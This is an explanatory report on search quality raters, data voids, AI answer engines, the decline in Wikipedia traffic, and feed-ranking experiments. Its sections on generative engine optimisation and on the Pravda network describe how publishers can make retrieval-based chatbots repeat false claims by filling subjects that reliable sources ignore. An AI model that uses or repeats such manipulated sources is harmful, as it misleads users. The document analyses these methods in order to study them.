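Google handles about 90% of the world's searches. It pays around 16,000 people to judge the quality of its results, according to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026). Their scores help Google decide whether a change to its ranking software is an improvement, but don't set the position of any page. Google now uses the pages it finds to write AI answers too. These answers often cite Wikipedia and may be reducing its readership.

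### Google's quality raters

The raters follow 182 pages of public guidelines. They judge how well a result meets the searcher's need and, separately, the quality of the page. For quality, they consider experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. On children's fevers, for example, a parent who has cared for a sick child has experience, a paediatrician has expertise, and a national health service has authority.

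Trust matters most, and the other three count mainly as evidence of it. The guidelines describe a trustworthy page as "accurate, honest, safe, and reliable", according to Express Writers, a marketing company. If the parent recommends aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children, the page is untrustworthy despite the parent's experience.

Raters also look up what independent sources say about a site. The guidelines suggest Wikipedia as one place to check, so its editors can influence a page's score even when Wikipedia isn't among the results.

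Google sets a stricter standard for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could harm society or people's health, finances or safety. A recent rewording of the definition explicitly includes government and civics, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions*. A page about polling hours therefore has to meet a higher standard than a page of film trivia.

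To test a ranking change, Google often shows a rater two sets of results for the same query, one from the current software and one from the proposed version. If raters usually prefer the new results, Google has a reason to adopt the change, which would then apply to billions of pages no rater has seen. If a rater gave the lowest score to an article on flu vaccines in the hypothetical *Port Ellery Courier*, that score would not move the article, but a change that favoured medical sites could lower its ranking even if no rater had read it.

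Google (2023) says that raters' scores "don't directly influence ranking", but they can do so indirectly. In September 2025, the judge in the US government's antitrust case against the company described a ranking model that Google trains partly on these scores. Google's John Mueller said in May 2026 that the raters' guidelines are not a guide to search ranking. Search Engine Roundtable added that they do show which pages Google wants to rank.

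Google publishes its criteria but not its raters' scores, so the *Courier* can't find out how they rated it. If the *Courier* had a rating on Wikipedia's perennial sources list, it could look that up and read the debate behind it.

### When there is nothing reliable to find

A data void is a query for which little reliable material exists. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018. *Data Voids*, by Golebiewski and danah boyd, explains that people can create a data void by inventing a phrase, such as "crisis actor", and filling the web with pages that use it.

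Suppose a blogger claims that Port Ellery's new water filters are making people ill and calls the illness "filter fever". On Monday, the phrase appears on one page. By Tuesday, a dozen sites have copied the post, and the blogger's followers are telling doubters to look it up. A search for the phrase returns 13 pages, all repeating the claim, and Google has no better page to rank above them.

The water company has published its test results under the title "Annual water quality report". They will appear in a search for "Port Ellery water safety" but may not appear in one for "filter fever", although modern search engines can sometimes match pages by meaning. On Friday, the *Courier* prints a story that uses the phrase "filter fever" and quotes a doctor, and Google can rank it first. People who searched before then may have concluded that 13 sources had confirmed the rumour.

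*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments that asked people to judge recent news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. In all five, searching made people more likely to believe false stories, by about 19% in the first. Among participants whose search results were recorded, the effect appeared mainly in those who got low-quality results.

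The wording of a search seemed to affect how reliable the results were. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine", and people who searched for that phrase were much more likely to get unreliable results than people who used more ordinary terms. Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality outlets, so it may make people more willing to believe whatever they look up. The experiments don't show that search engines are generally harmful, since people mostly use them for questions that have plenty of reliable answers.

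### How much search depends on Wikipedia

Wikipedia supplies many of the answers people find through search engines. In *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017) gave volunteers a browser extension that secretly removed Wikipedia from their Google results. The volunteers then clicked on significantly fewer results, which suggests that they found the remaining pages less useful. The researchers judged that Wikipedia probably mattered more to the quality of the results than many improvements to the search algorithm.

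Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *A Deeper Investigation of the Importance of Wikipedia Links to Search Engine Results*, checked three American search engines and found Wikipedia links on 67% to 84% of results pages for common and trending queries, often where users could see them without scrolling. The links were less common for medical queries, perhaps because hospitals and health agencies compete for those places. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, describes work suggesting that "an enormous portion" of successful searches would fail without Wikipedia.

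These findings mean that search engines can use Wikipedia directly, as well as model their reliability rankings on it. A search engine that puts Wikipedia articles near the top already benefits from the editors' judgements about sources, without scoring every outlet those editors have considered. The benefit is smallest for new rumours like "filter fever", which Wikipedia can't cover until a reliable source has.

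### Letting users choose outlets

Google's Preferred Sources feature lets users influence which outlets appear in the "Top Stories" section of its search results. Users click an icon beside the section and select outlets, whose articles then appear there more often if the outlets have recent coverage of the subject. Google introduced the feature in the United States and India in August 2025 and began extending it worldwide that December, by which time users had selected nearly 90,000 different sources. Google said that people clicked through to a site twice as often, on average, after selecting it.

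The feature could help the *Courier* because its readers can select it even if it is unknown elsewhere. Fans of its partisan rival, the *Ellery Patriot*, can do the same. Clicks are evidence that people like the outlets they select, not that those outlets are accurate. As with ranking controls on social media, the people who read the most junk news may be the least likely to use the feature.

### How an AI answer picks its sources

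AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results, and outside audits have found them on about 18% of searches. Chatbots that search the web produce answers in much the same way:

1. Retrieval: the system turns the question into one or more search queries and collects pages that match.
2. Selection: it picks out passages that seem to answer the question.
3. Summary: a language model writes an answer from those passages, sometimes adding things it learned in training.
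4. Citation: the system attaches links to the sources.

Each step can go wrong. A search for "filter fever" on Tuesday would retrieve only the rumour. On Friday, the system might retrieve the *Courier*'s article but select the paragraph that describes the rumour instead of the one where the doctor rejects it. The model could then turn "a blogger claims the filters cause illness" into "the filters cause illness", and the system could cite the *Courier* for a claim that its article corrects.

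Source ratings could help with retrieving and selecting sources, but they wouldn't stop a model from misreading a good article or attaching the wrong link to a sentence.

In May 2024, soon after Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States, Google recommended eating at least one small rock a day in response to a search for how many rocks a person should eat. The advice came from a satirical article in *The Onion* that a geology software company had republished. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said that hardly anyone had asked the question before and called it a data void. An ordinary results page might have listed the same article, but readers would have been more likely to see that it was a joke.

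Few people check the sources of an AI answer. A 2025 Pew Research Center study found that people clicked a link in the AI summary on only 1% of visits to search results pages that showed a summary. Wikipedia's readers rarely click on citations either, but those who find a mistake can correct it for everyone, which users of an AI answer usually can't do.

### How often AI answers get the news wrong

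The largest tests of AI answers about news come from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For their *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20% (EBU, 2025).

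Google's Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The other three averaged about 35%, assuming each assistant gave the same number of answers. The toolkit the EBU and BBC published alongside the study describes answers that cited links that did not exist, credited a broadcaster with a report the broadcaster had taken from a news agency, or wrongly described which sources were available.

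In a similar test several months earlier, BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers. In the next round, they found them in 37%. The later answers date from May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models that produced them, so today's error rates may be considerably lower.

The questions also included an instruction to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible, which most users would not give. This gave the journalists a good basis for checking the answers but gave the assistants more chances to misattribute something. The journalists work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and they did not apply the same test to newspaper stories or Wikipedia articles. The study is therefore good evidence that the assistants made many mistakes, but not that they made more than other sources people might have used.

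### Pages written for AI systems

Some websites publish pages mainly for AI systems to find. Grounding Page's *Google Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026), for example, says it supports "retrieval stabilization in AI-powered search and answer systems". Marketers call this generative engine optimisation. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2024) found that changes such as adding statistics, quotations and citations could make a page up to 40% more visible in AI answers. A careful writer might add these to support a claim, but someone could also add them to a false story.

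The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages and have few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller problem. The four chatbots tested repeated false claims in 5% of their answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%, often while warning that the claims were disputed. They cited these sites mainly when there was little reliable material on the subject. The researchers concluded that gaps in coverage explained the citations better than successful manipulation of the models.

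The two results may differ because the studies asked different kinds of questions. NewsGuard used only claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts assumed that a claim was true or asked for an article supporting it. Even if the second study is right about the cause, someone who wants to mislead a chatbot can look for subjects that reliable sources have ignored. Publishing millions of pages would do little to change the answer to a well-covered question, but a handful might be enough to change an answer about "filter fever". An AI system could guard against this by saying that it can't find a reliable answer, though it would then be less useful for obscure questions that it would have answered correctly.

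### Fewer readers for Wikipedia

McMahon and colleagues found in 2017 that Google reduced Wikipedia's traffic by showing its content directly in search results. AI answers go further, because they can combine several articles to answer a specific question.

In May 2025 Maryana Iskander, then chief executive of the Wikimedia Foundation, said that Wikipedia's page views had not yet shown signs of decline, according to Axios' *Wikipedia weathers AI, political storms* (2025). That October, the foundation reported that human page views had fallen about 8% from a year earlier. After improving its bot detection, it had found that some of the apparent readers that spring were bots disguised as people. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the foundation calls the loss of visits from Google a structural decline and says that nearly 90% of visitors have historically arrived through Google, while industry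 estimates put search engines' share of traffic at 70% to 80%.

Published figures for the decline vary widely because they measure different things.

| Change | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About −5% | Effect of AI Overviews on search visits to English Wikipedia | May to December 2024 |
| About −8% | Human page views of Wikipedia | 2025 compared with 2024 |
| −9% | Page views of all Wikimedia projects | 2016 to 2025 |
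| −26% | Page views of important articles in eight languages | 2016–19 average to the year ending March 2026 |

The first figure, from Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), is the only one that isolates the effect of an AI product. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, but had not done so in Germany or France when the study period ended that December. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the researchers compared English articles with their German and French versions, using roughly 500,000 pairs for each language.

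Average monthly search visits per article fell from 4,222 to 3,559 in English, or 15.7%, and from 624 to 557 in German, or 10.8%. The calculation divides what remained of the English traffic by what remained of the German:

effect = (0.843 ÷ 0.892) − 1 = −5.5%

The comparison with French gives −4.8%. About two-thirds of the English decline therefore also occurred in German, where AI Overviews were not yet standard. Seasonal changes or other long-term causes could explain that part.

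The method assumes that English and German traffic would otherwise have changed at the same rate. If English speakers were also taking up chatbots faster in 2024, the estimate would include some of that effect. The estimate also depends on the comparison language. A comparison with Japanese, over a shorter period, gives a decline of 16.5%, though the researchers consider Japanese less suitable because its readership differs more from the English one. Many readers in the English data never saw an AI Overview, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than 5%.

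For the sampled articles, the estimate amounts to about 100 million fewer visits a month, or about 0.7% of Wikimedia's monthly page views in 2025. This leaves out other articles those visitors would have opened. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Google has argued that AI Overviews help people find useful pages and encourage them to search more. That may be true for some sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which activity on Reddit, which AI Overviews often link to, increased after people began seeing AI Overviews.

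### AI or changing habits?

Former Wikimedia Foundation chair Christophe Henner thinks AI is speeding up a decline that has deeper causes. Page views across Wikimedia's projects fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users rose 83%. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026) argues that younger people scroll through feeds and read fragments instead of looking things up in articles. This explanation fits the long decline better than chatbots alone, since ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022.

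*Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026) compared page views in eight languages for 5,000 articles that editors consider especially important. Articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85% of their views, while biographies and geography articles lost less than 10% in half the languages. The ranking of subjects was almost the same in all eight. This is consistent with people taking homework and technical questions to chatbots, though they could also be taking them to YouTube or specialist apps.

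But English Wikipedia lost only 15% of its views, less than any other edition in the sample, even though English speakers have used chatbots heavily. In English, the 10% of articles with the most recent substantial edits lost 7% of their views, while the 10% that had gone longest without one lost 34%. In Japanese, there was almost no difference between the two groups. Villa thinks language models are probably the largest cause of the decline, but also points to social media, apps and changes in Google's search results.

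### From fewer readers to fewer editors

People often become editors after noticing a mistake in an article they are reading. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion monthly readers and 273,000 editors, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. If that ratio stayed the same, losing 8% of readers would eventually mean losing about 22,000 editors. The real loss could be smaller, because AI answers easily satisfy people who only want a date or a definition, and those people would probably never have edited.

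New registrations fell 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, according to Henner. That is four times the percentage drop in page views, so a shortage of readers can't explain most of it. Total edits rose 37% over the same period. Henner sees this as a sign that Wikipedia increasingly depends on a shrinking group of committed volunteers.

Some evidence suggests that editors contribute less when they lose their audience. Zhang and Zhu reported in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (2011) that when the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, editors outside the block reduced their contributions by an average of 42.8%. The block also suddenly cut those editors off from their collaborators, so a gradual loss of readers might have a weaker effect. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study which found that articles similar to ChatGPT's answers lost more readers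 than other articles did after ChatGPT launched. There was weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less.

If editing did decline, the AI systems that use Wikipedia would draw on older and less carefully checked material. The Wikimedia Foundation now charges companies such as Google and Meta for their heavy use of Wikipedia and limits some programs that copy it, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). Those payments could make up for donations lost when fewer people visit the site, but they would do less to replace editors, who are volunteers and mostly start out as readers.

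## What field experiments found when feeds carried more reliable news

Many efforts to improve feeds try to reduce unreliable content. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, used a simulation to argue that getting people to accept reliable news slightly more often would usually do more good than stopping them from believing any misinformation at all. Other researchers have added news to people's real feeds, or labelled the sources there, and measured what changed.

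### The case for adding news

In the simulation, 95% of the news comes from reliable sources and 5% from unreliable ones, roughly what studies of American and European news diets had found. People accept 60% of the reliable items and 30% of the misinformation. The quality of what they believe is then:

score = (reliable items accepted − misinformation accepted) ÷ all items × 100

Out of 100 items, the average person accepts 57 reliable ones and 1.5 pieces of misinformation, for a score of 55.5 (the difference between the two). Rejecting all misinformation would add 1.5 points. Each percentage point increase in the acceptance of reliable news adds 0.95 points, so raising acceptance from 60% to 61.6% would improve the score by about as much.

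| Misinformation as share of news | Share of misinformation accepted | Rise in acceptance of reliable news that would do as much good as rejecting all misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 5% | 30% | 1.6 percentage points |
| 5% | 90% | 4.7 percentage points |
| 10% | 30% | 3.3 percentage points |
| 50% | 30% | 30 percentage points |

Acerbi and colleagues report slightly lower figures, such as one percentage point instead of 1.6. This is probably because acceptance rates in their simulation vary from person to person but can't fall below 0%, so setting the average to zero still leaves people accepting about 8% of misinformation.

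The last row is for someone who gets half their news from unreliable sources. Such people are rare, but for them, fighting misinformation would be much more worthwhile than the averages suggest.

Misinformation might also make people distrust reliable news. The researchers tested this by assuming that each piece of misinformation a person accepted made them less likely to accept reliable news later. Even when this effect was 100 times as strong as the opposite one, a small rise in acceptance of reliable news did more good than eliminating belief in misinformation.

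The score counts every item equally, though some false stories do far more harm than others. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a reliable report could counter each false one, and that accepting the correction would then do as much good as the falsehood does harm. This works only if the same person sees both. Someone who believes a false rumour that Port Ellery's polling stations close early gains little from ten accurate stories about the harbour.

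The model is about whether people believe the news they see, so it can't predict what happens when a feed carries more of it.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* describes a trial of five ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X. Jonathan Stray led the trial, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. The 9,386 participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed on a computer, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The control group's posts went through the same server, with the same delay, but came back unchanged.

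Three of the algorithms came from a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two. Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the election, and in the week before the presidential inauguration in January 2025.

The main question was whether the algorithms would reduce affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Participants rated each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and said how comfortable they were having friends from each party.

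The algorithm most relevant to reliability was Add News, which the researchers tested on 1,444 people. It inserted posts from 95 outlets that both NewsGuard and Ad Fontes rated as highly reliable. A quarter of the posts came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The added posts could make up no more than 15% of the posts a user saw in a day, and the algorithm didn't remove anything to fit them in. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook had made news less visible over the previous few years, which left room for more news on that platform at least.

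Add News matched stories to each user's interests. It took 50 posts from the user's recent feeds and found the five most similar news stories for each post. The stories that came up most often went into a queue for that user. Someone whose feed was mostly about football would tend to get news about football. The system didn't check the political balance again after this step, so one person's selection could lean left or right.

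### What Add News changed

The table shows each algorithm's effect relative to the control group, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | What it did | Affective polarisation | Reported experience | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted news from reliable outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Raised constructive posts and lowered hostile ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 |
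| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 |

Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, but it was small, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 48th percentile. The margin of error runs from about −0.08 to −0.01, so the trial can't show that Add News worked better than the other algorithms. With five algorithms and eight survey outcomes, about two of the 40 results would be significant by chance alone, and the researchers found five.

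Across all five algorithms, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. The researchers say this would reverse about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Roughly half of the overall reduction in polarisation came from people feeling cooler towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other.

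Add News was supposed to increase people's knowledge of the news, but it had no significant effect. The margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.04 standard deviations. The test may have been too crude to detect much learning, because each survey asked about only five headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to make them false. In one, a federal court had ruled that Google was not an illegal monopoly, when it had ruled the opposite. The headlines were about leading political stories, whereas Add News chose stories that resembled what each person already saw, so a football fan might have learned things that the surveys didn't cover.

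The trial also had practical problems. Add News did not start on Facebook until 21 October, eight days before the pre-election survey opened, and its collection of new Facebook posts broke down around the week of that survey.

It is unclear why people became less polarised if they didn't learn more. News from the other side's outlets may have made that side seem more reasonable, or the extra posts may have diluted the partisan content in people's feeds.

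People in the Add News group also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The survey asked whether, in the previous two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. The researchers suggest that news can be upsetting and that replacing political posts may have removed some that people valued. The second explanation doesn't fit Add News well, because it only pushed other posts further down and removed none. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had little chance to test and refine the algorithms with users beforehand.

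### Time on each platform

Participants in the Add News comparison spent an average of 8.4 minutes a day on the three platforms on their computers.

| Platform | Average minutes a day | Effect of Add News | Percentage change | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.47 | −0.38 | −7% | Yes |
| X | 2.95 | +0.19 | +6% | No |
| Reddit | 1.73 | −0.04 | −2% | No |

The loss on Facebook was 23 seconds a day. For the three platforms combined, the researchers estimate a loss of 0.03 minutes, though the separate effects for each platform add up to a loss of 0.23 minutes. Either loss is small, at no more than about 3% of the total. Add News also made no significant difference to how often people liked, shared or otherwise engaged with posts.

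*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* emphasizes different figures, including a gain of 0.32 minutes on X for all the algorithms combined. These figures are almost identical to the results for the two bridging algorithms alone, and the five separate effects on X average only about +0.13 minutes. The results for each algorithm are therefore a safer guide. They also show that the effects depended on the platform. Challenging Stereotypes increased time on X by 0.36 minutes a day, while Diverse Approval reduced it by 0.51, and the researchers don't know why.

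### Who stayed, and what the trial missed

The researchers screened more than 255,000 people to find participants. About 17,000 installed the extension, but many removed it within a week, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. Of those who kept it for at least a week, 53% answered one of the two later surveys.

The Add News group's completion rate was within one percentage point of the control group's, so Add News is unlikely to have driven away the people who disliked it. That kind of dropout would have biased the results most. The people who stayed may still differ from ordinary users. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and all of them had agreed to let researchers change their feeds.

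The effects may also have differed by party. Across all five algorithms, news knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who weren't Democrats but did not change significantly among Democrats. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so it could be due to chance, but a platform would need to check it before making such a change for everyone.

The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. If inserted posts took as long to read as others, participants would have spent about 75 seconds a day reading news (15% of 8.4 minutes). Stray and colleagues expect that changing phone feeds too would reduce polarisation more. That seems plausible, but it might also worsen people's experience more. The trial measured time on Facebook only on computers, so if someone found the news annoying and switched to a phone, this would have counted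 as less time.

### Whether people read the news they are offered

People don't always read the news a platform shows them. *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of increasing news viewing among 2,142 frequent YouTube users. Some participants saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section. For others, a browser extension played news videos in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm would treat them as people who watched news.

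The videos came from reliable, politically balanced outlets, chosen using Ad Fontes' ratings. To find the best way to influence the algorithm, the researchers had first tested different approaches on 8,600 automated accounts that replayed real people's viewing histories.

The banner had no measurable effect. The background videos led YouTube to recommend more news, and people then watched more of it. Both changes lasted after the extension stopped playing the videos. Recommendations and viewing also became more politically varied, especially for conservatives. Recommendations had a larger effect on viewing than viewing had on later recommendations. This suggests that many people will watch news if it is easy to find, even when reminders don't persuade them to look for it. A platform could change its recommendations directly, without background videos.

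Labelling sources had much less effect than changing recommendations. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) asked a randomly chosen half of their participants to install NewsGuard's browser extension in mid-2020. The extension put a green shield beside reliable sources and a red one beside unreliable ones in search results and social media feeds, but didn't change the order in which items appeared.

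After about three weeks, browsing records from 968 participants showed no significant change in the reliability of the news they read. Among the 3,337 people who answered both surveys, the labels also did not reduce belief in popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. Most participants had little room to improve. More than 65% had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial, and the average NewsGuard score of the news people read was already 87.6 out of 100.

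The tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets seemed to improve. The average score of the news they read rose by about 5% while the labels were on and by about 9% in the two weeks after NewsGuard started charging and the free labels disappeared. Aslett and colleagues think these people may have learned which sites to avoid. But this group had only about 97 people, and the researchers ran this analysis after finding no effect overall. The result fits the simulation, in which fighting misinformation matters most for people who see a lot of it.

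### Whether people learn from it

The clearest gains in knowledge came from asking people to follow news accounts. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,395 people in France and Germany in March 2024. For two weeks, some followed two news accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp, such as France Info or the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, while a control group followed accounts about subjects like food, films and art. Everyone was asked to turn on notifications.

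News followers gained slightly more knowledge of current affairs than the control group, by 0.07 standard deviations, and their trust in the news rose by 0.13. They also became slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, by 0.06, because they came to believe more true stories, not because they rejected more false ones. This kind of change was the most valuable in the simulation, but here it was very small. People answered an average of 0.12 more questions correctly in a quiz of up to seven.

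Notifications may explain much of the difference from Add News. People who followed the accounts but didn't turn on notifications showed no significant gains, while those who fully complied gained 0.12 standard deviations in knowledge. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the people who turned on notifications may have already been more interested in the news. Still, it is unclear whether the stories would have taught people anything if they had appeared only in the feed. On WhatsApp, users had to open a separate tab to see the channels they followed.

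Yu and colleagues found that people's beliefs became no more accurate, even though the YouTube users watched more news. General news may not help much with a particular test question, but messages about a chosen subject can address it directly. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026), in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, used Instagram advertisements to put verified information in the feeds of people who didn't read news. They ran 48 quasi-experiments on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and election integrity, and report that the advertisements made people's beliefs more accurate. Quasi-experiments don't assign people to groups entirely at random, so they give weaker evidence than the other trials here.

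### Whether it changes how people feel about the other party

An earlier Facebook trial gives some support to the polarisation result for Add News. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly varied which news outlets users were encouraged to subscribe to. People who saw more news from outlets with opposing politics became less negative about the other party. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1 point on the 100-point scale. Levy found no evidence that the outlets' politics changed people's political opinions.

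Levy selected outlets for their politics, so the trial tested exposure to opposing views more than exposure to reliable news. Add News combined reliability with political balance, and neither trial can separate the effects of the two. A platform that added equally reliable news from only one political side might not reduce polarisation.

Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets that leaned against their politics, even when people had subscribed to those outlets. Asking people to follow better sources may therefore achieve little unless the ranking also changes.

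Reordering existing posts can have a similar effect to adding news. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), by Piccardi and colleagues, tested an extension that moved hostile political posts down users' feeds on X. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts were about 2.1 points less polarised.

The YouTube trial and the trial of news accounts found no significant effect on polarisation, but this doesn't contradict the Add News result. If the YouTube trial had three groups of equal size, each had about 700 people, and a trial that small would usually miss an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. The trial of news accounts, with 3,395 people, was probably also too small to detect an effect of that size.

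### The chronological feed and Facebook's emergency changes

In 2020, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the US election. Guess and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users saw more untrustworthy content and spent much less time on the platforms, but their levels of polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

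The experiment seemed to show that Facebook's algorithm protected users from unreliable news. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to the algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, including a boost for publishers with high quality scores. The control group's feeds therefore contained less misinformation than usual.

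Suppose 3% of the posts in a normal algorithmic feed came from untrustworthy sources, compared with 2% after the emergency changes and 4% in a chronological feed. Switching to the chronological feed would increase the share by a third if users had the normal algorithm, and double it if they had the emergency version. An experiment that covered both periods would measure an increase somewhere in between, and readers might overestimate how well the normal algorithm filtered out misinformation.

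Despite this objection, the experiment can still help in judging reliability ranking. If Bagchi and colleagues are right, Facebook could substantially reduce exposure to unreliable sources by changing its ranking, and did so when it considered the risk high enough. However, Facebook made several emergency changes at once, during an unusual period in the news, so their combined effect doesn't show how much the boost for good publishers achieved by itself.

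The objection that the emergency changes improved the comparison feed, and so might have hidden a small benefit of the chronological feed, also matters less for the finding about polarisation. A later experiment on X likewise found no effect on affective polarisation from switching between the two kinds of feed.

That experiment instead found that people who used X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks became more conservative in their policy priorities and their views on the war in Ukraine, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they switched it off. Switching a platform to ranking by reliability might therefore bring only part of the benefit at first, because people would still follow accounts they found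 through the old ranking.

### Comparing the effects and the cost in use

| Trial | Affective polarisation | Knowledge or accuracy of beliefs | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044 | No significant change | Facebook time down 7%, no significant change elsewhere |
| Levy | −0.03 | Not compared here | Not compared here |
| Yu and colleagues | No significant change | No significant change | No loss |
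| Altay and colleagues | No significant change | +0.06 to +0.07 | Not compared here |
| Chronological feed | No significant change | No significant change | Much less time |

The effects in the table are in standard deviations. None of these trials produced a significant improvement in both polarisation and knowledge, so a platform would have to choose which to prioritise. It could insert balanced news to reduce polarisation, or encourage people to follow news accounts and turn on notifications to improve knowledge. Combining the two might achieve both, but these trials didn't test that.

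Adding reliable news seems to reduce use of a platform far less than abandoning personalised ranking does. Yu and colleagues found no reduction in the time people spent on YouTube, perhaps because users could ignore a recommended news video more easily than a post in the middle of their feed. Having a choice of outlets may matter too. In the trial of news accounts, 51% of those who had followed the accounts said they were unlikely to unfollow them afterwards, and many of their comments were enthusiastic. They had agreed to follow specific accounts, whereas people in the Add News group had no say in which outlets appeared.

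The Facebook loss might also shrink with time. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell at first but recovered within three months. Add News ran for about that long, but the published figures average the whole period, so they don't show whether people spent less time on Facebook at the end than at the beginning.

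## How reliability ranking fails

The Add News trial chose stories by outlet, on the assumption that anything a highly rated outlet publishes is worth promoting. That is usually true, but some of the most damaging stories on social media have come from well-regarded newspapers. Publishers and recommender systems also adjust to reliability ranking once it applies to everyone, which can cause failures that a trial with a few thousand people can't reveal.

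### Misleading stories from reliable outlets

In early 2021, the *Chicago Tribune* ran a story with a headline that began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". The headline was true, but it suggested that the vaccine was to blame, while the article said that the cause of death was uncertain. The story got 54.9 million views on Facebook, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Most of those people probably saw only the headline. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* describes a study of 35 million Facebook posts in which people had shared 75% of news links without clicking on them first.

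Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much harm such stories did. They showed thousands of people the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. The main predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested the vaccine was bad for health. The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed vaccine links on Facebook, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

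The COVID vaccine links studied on Facebook had 2.7 billion views in total. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false got 0.3% of those views, and links to low-credibility domains got 5.1%. Flagged links did more harm per view, but far more people saw unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine. The unflagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, about 46 times the 0.05 points for flagged links, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

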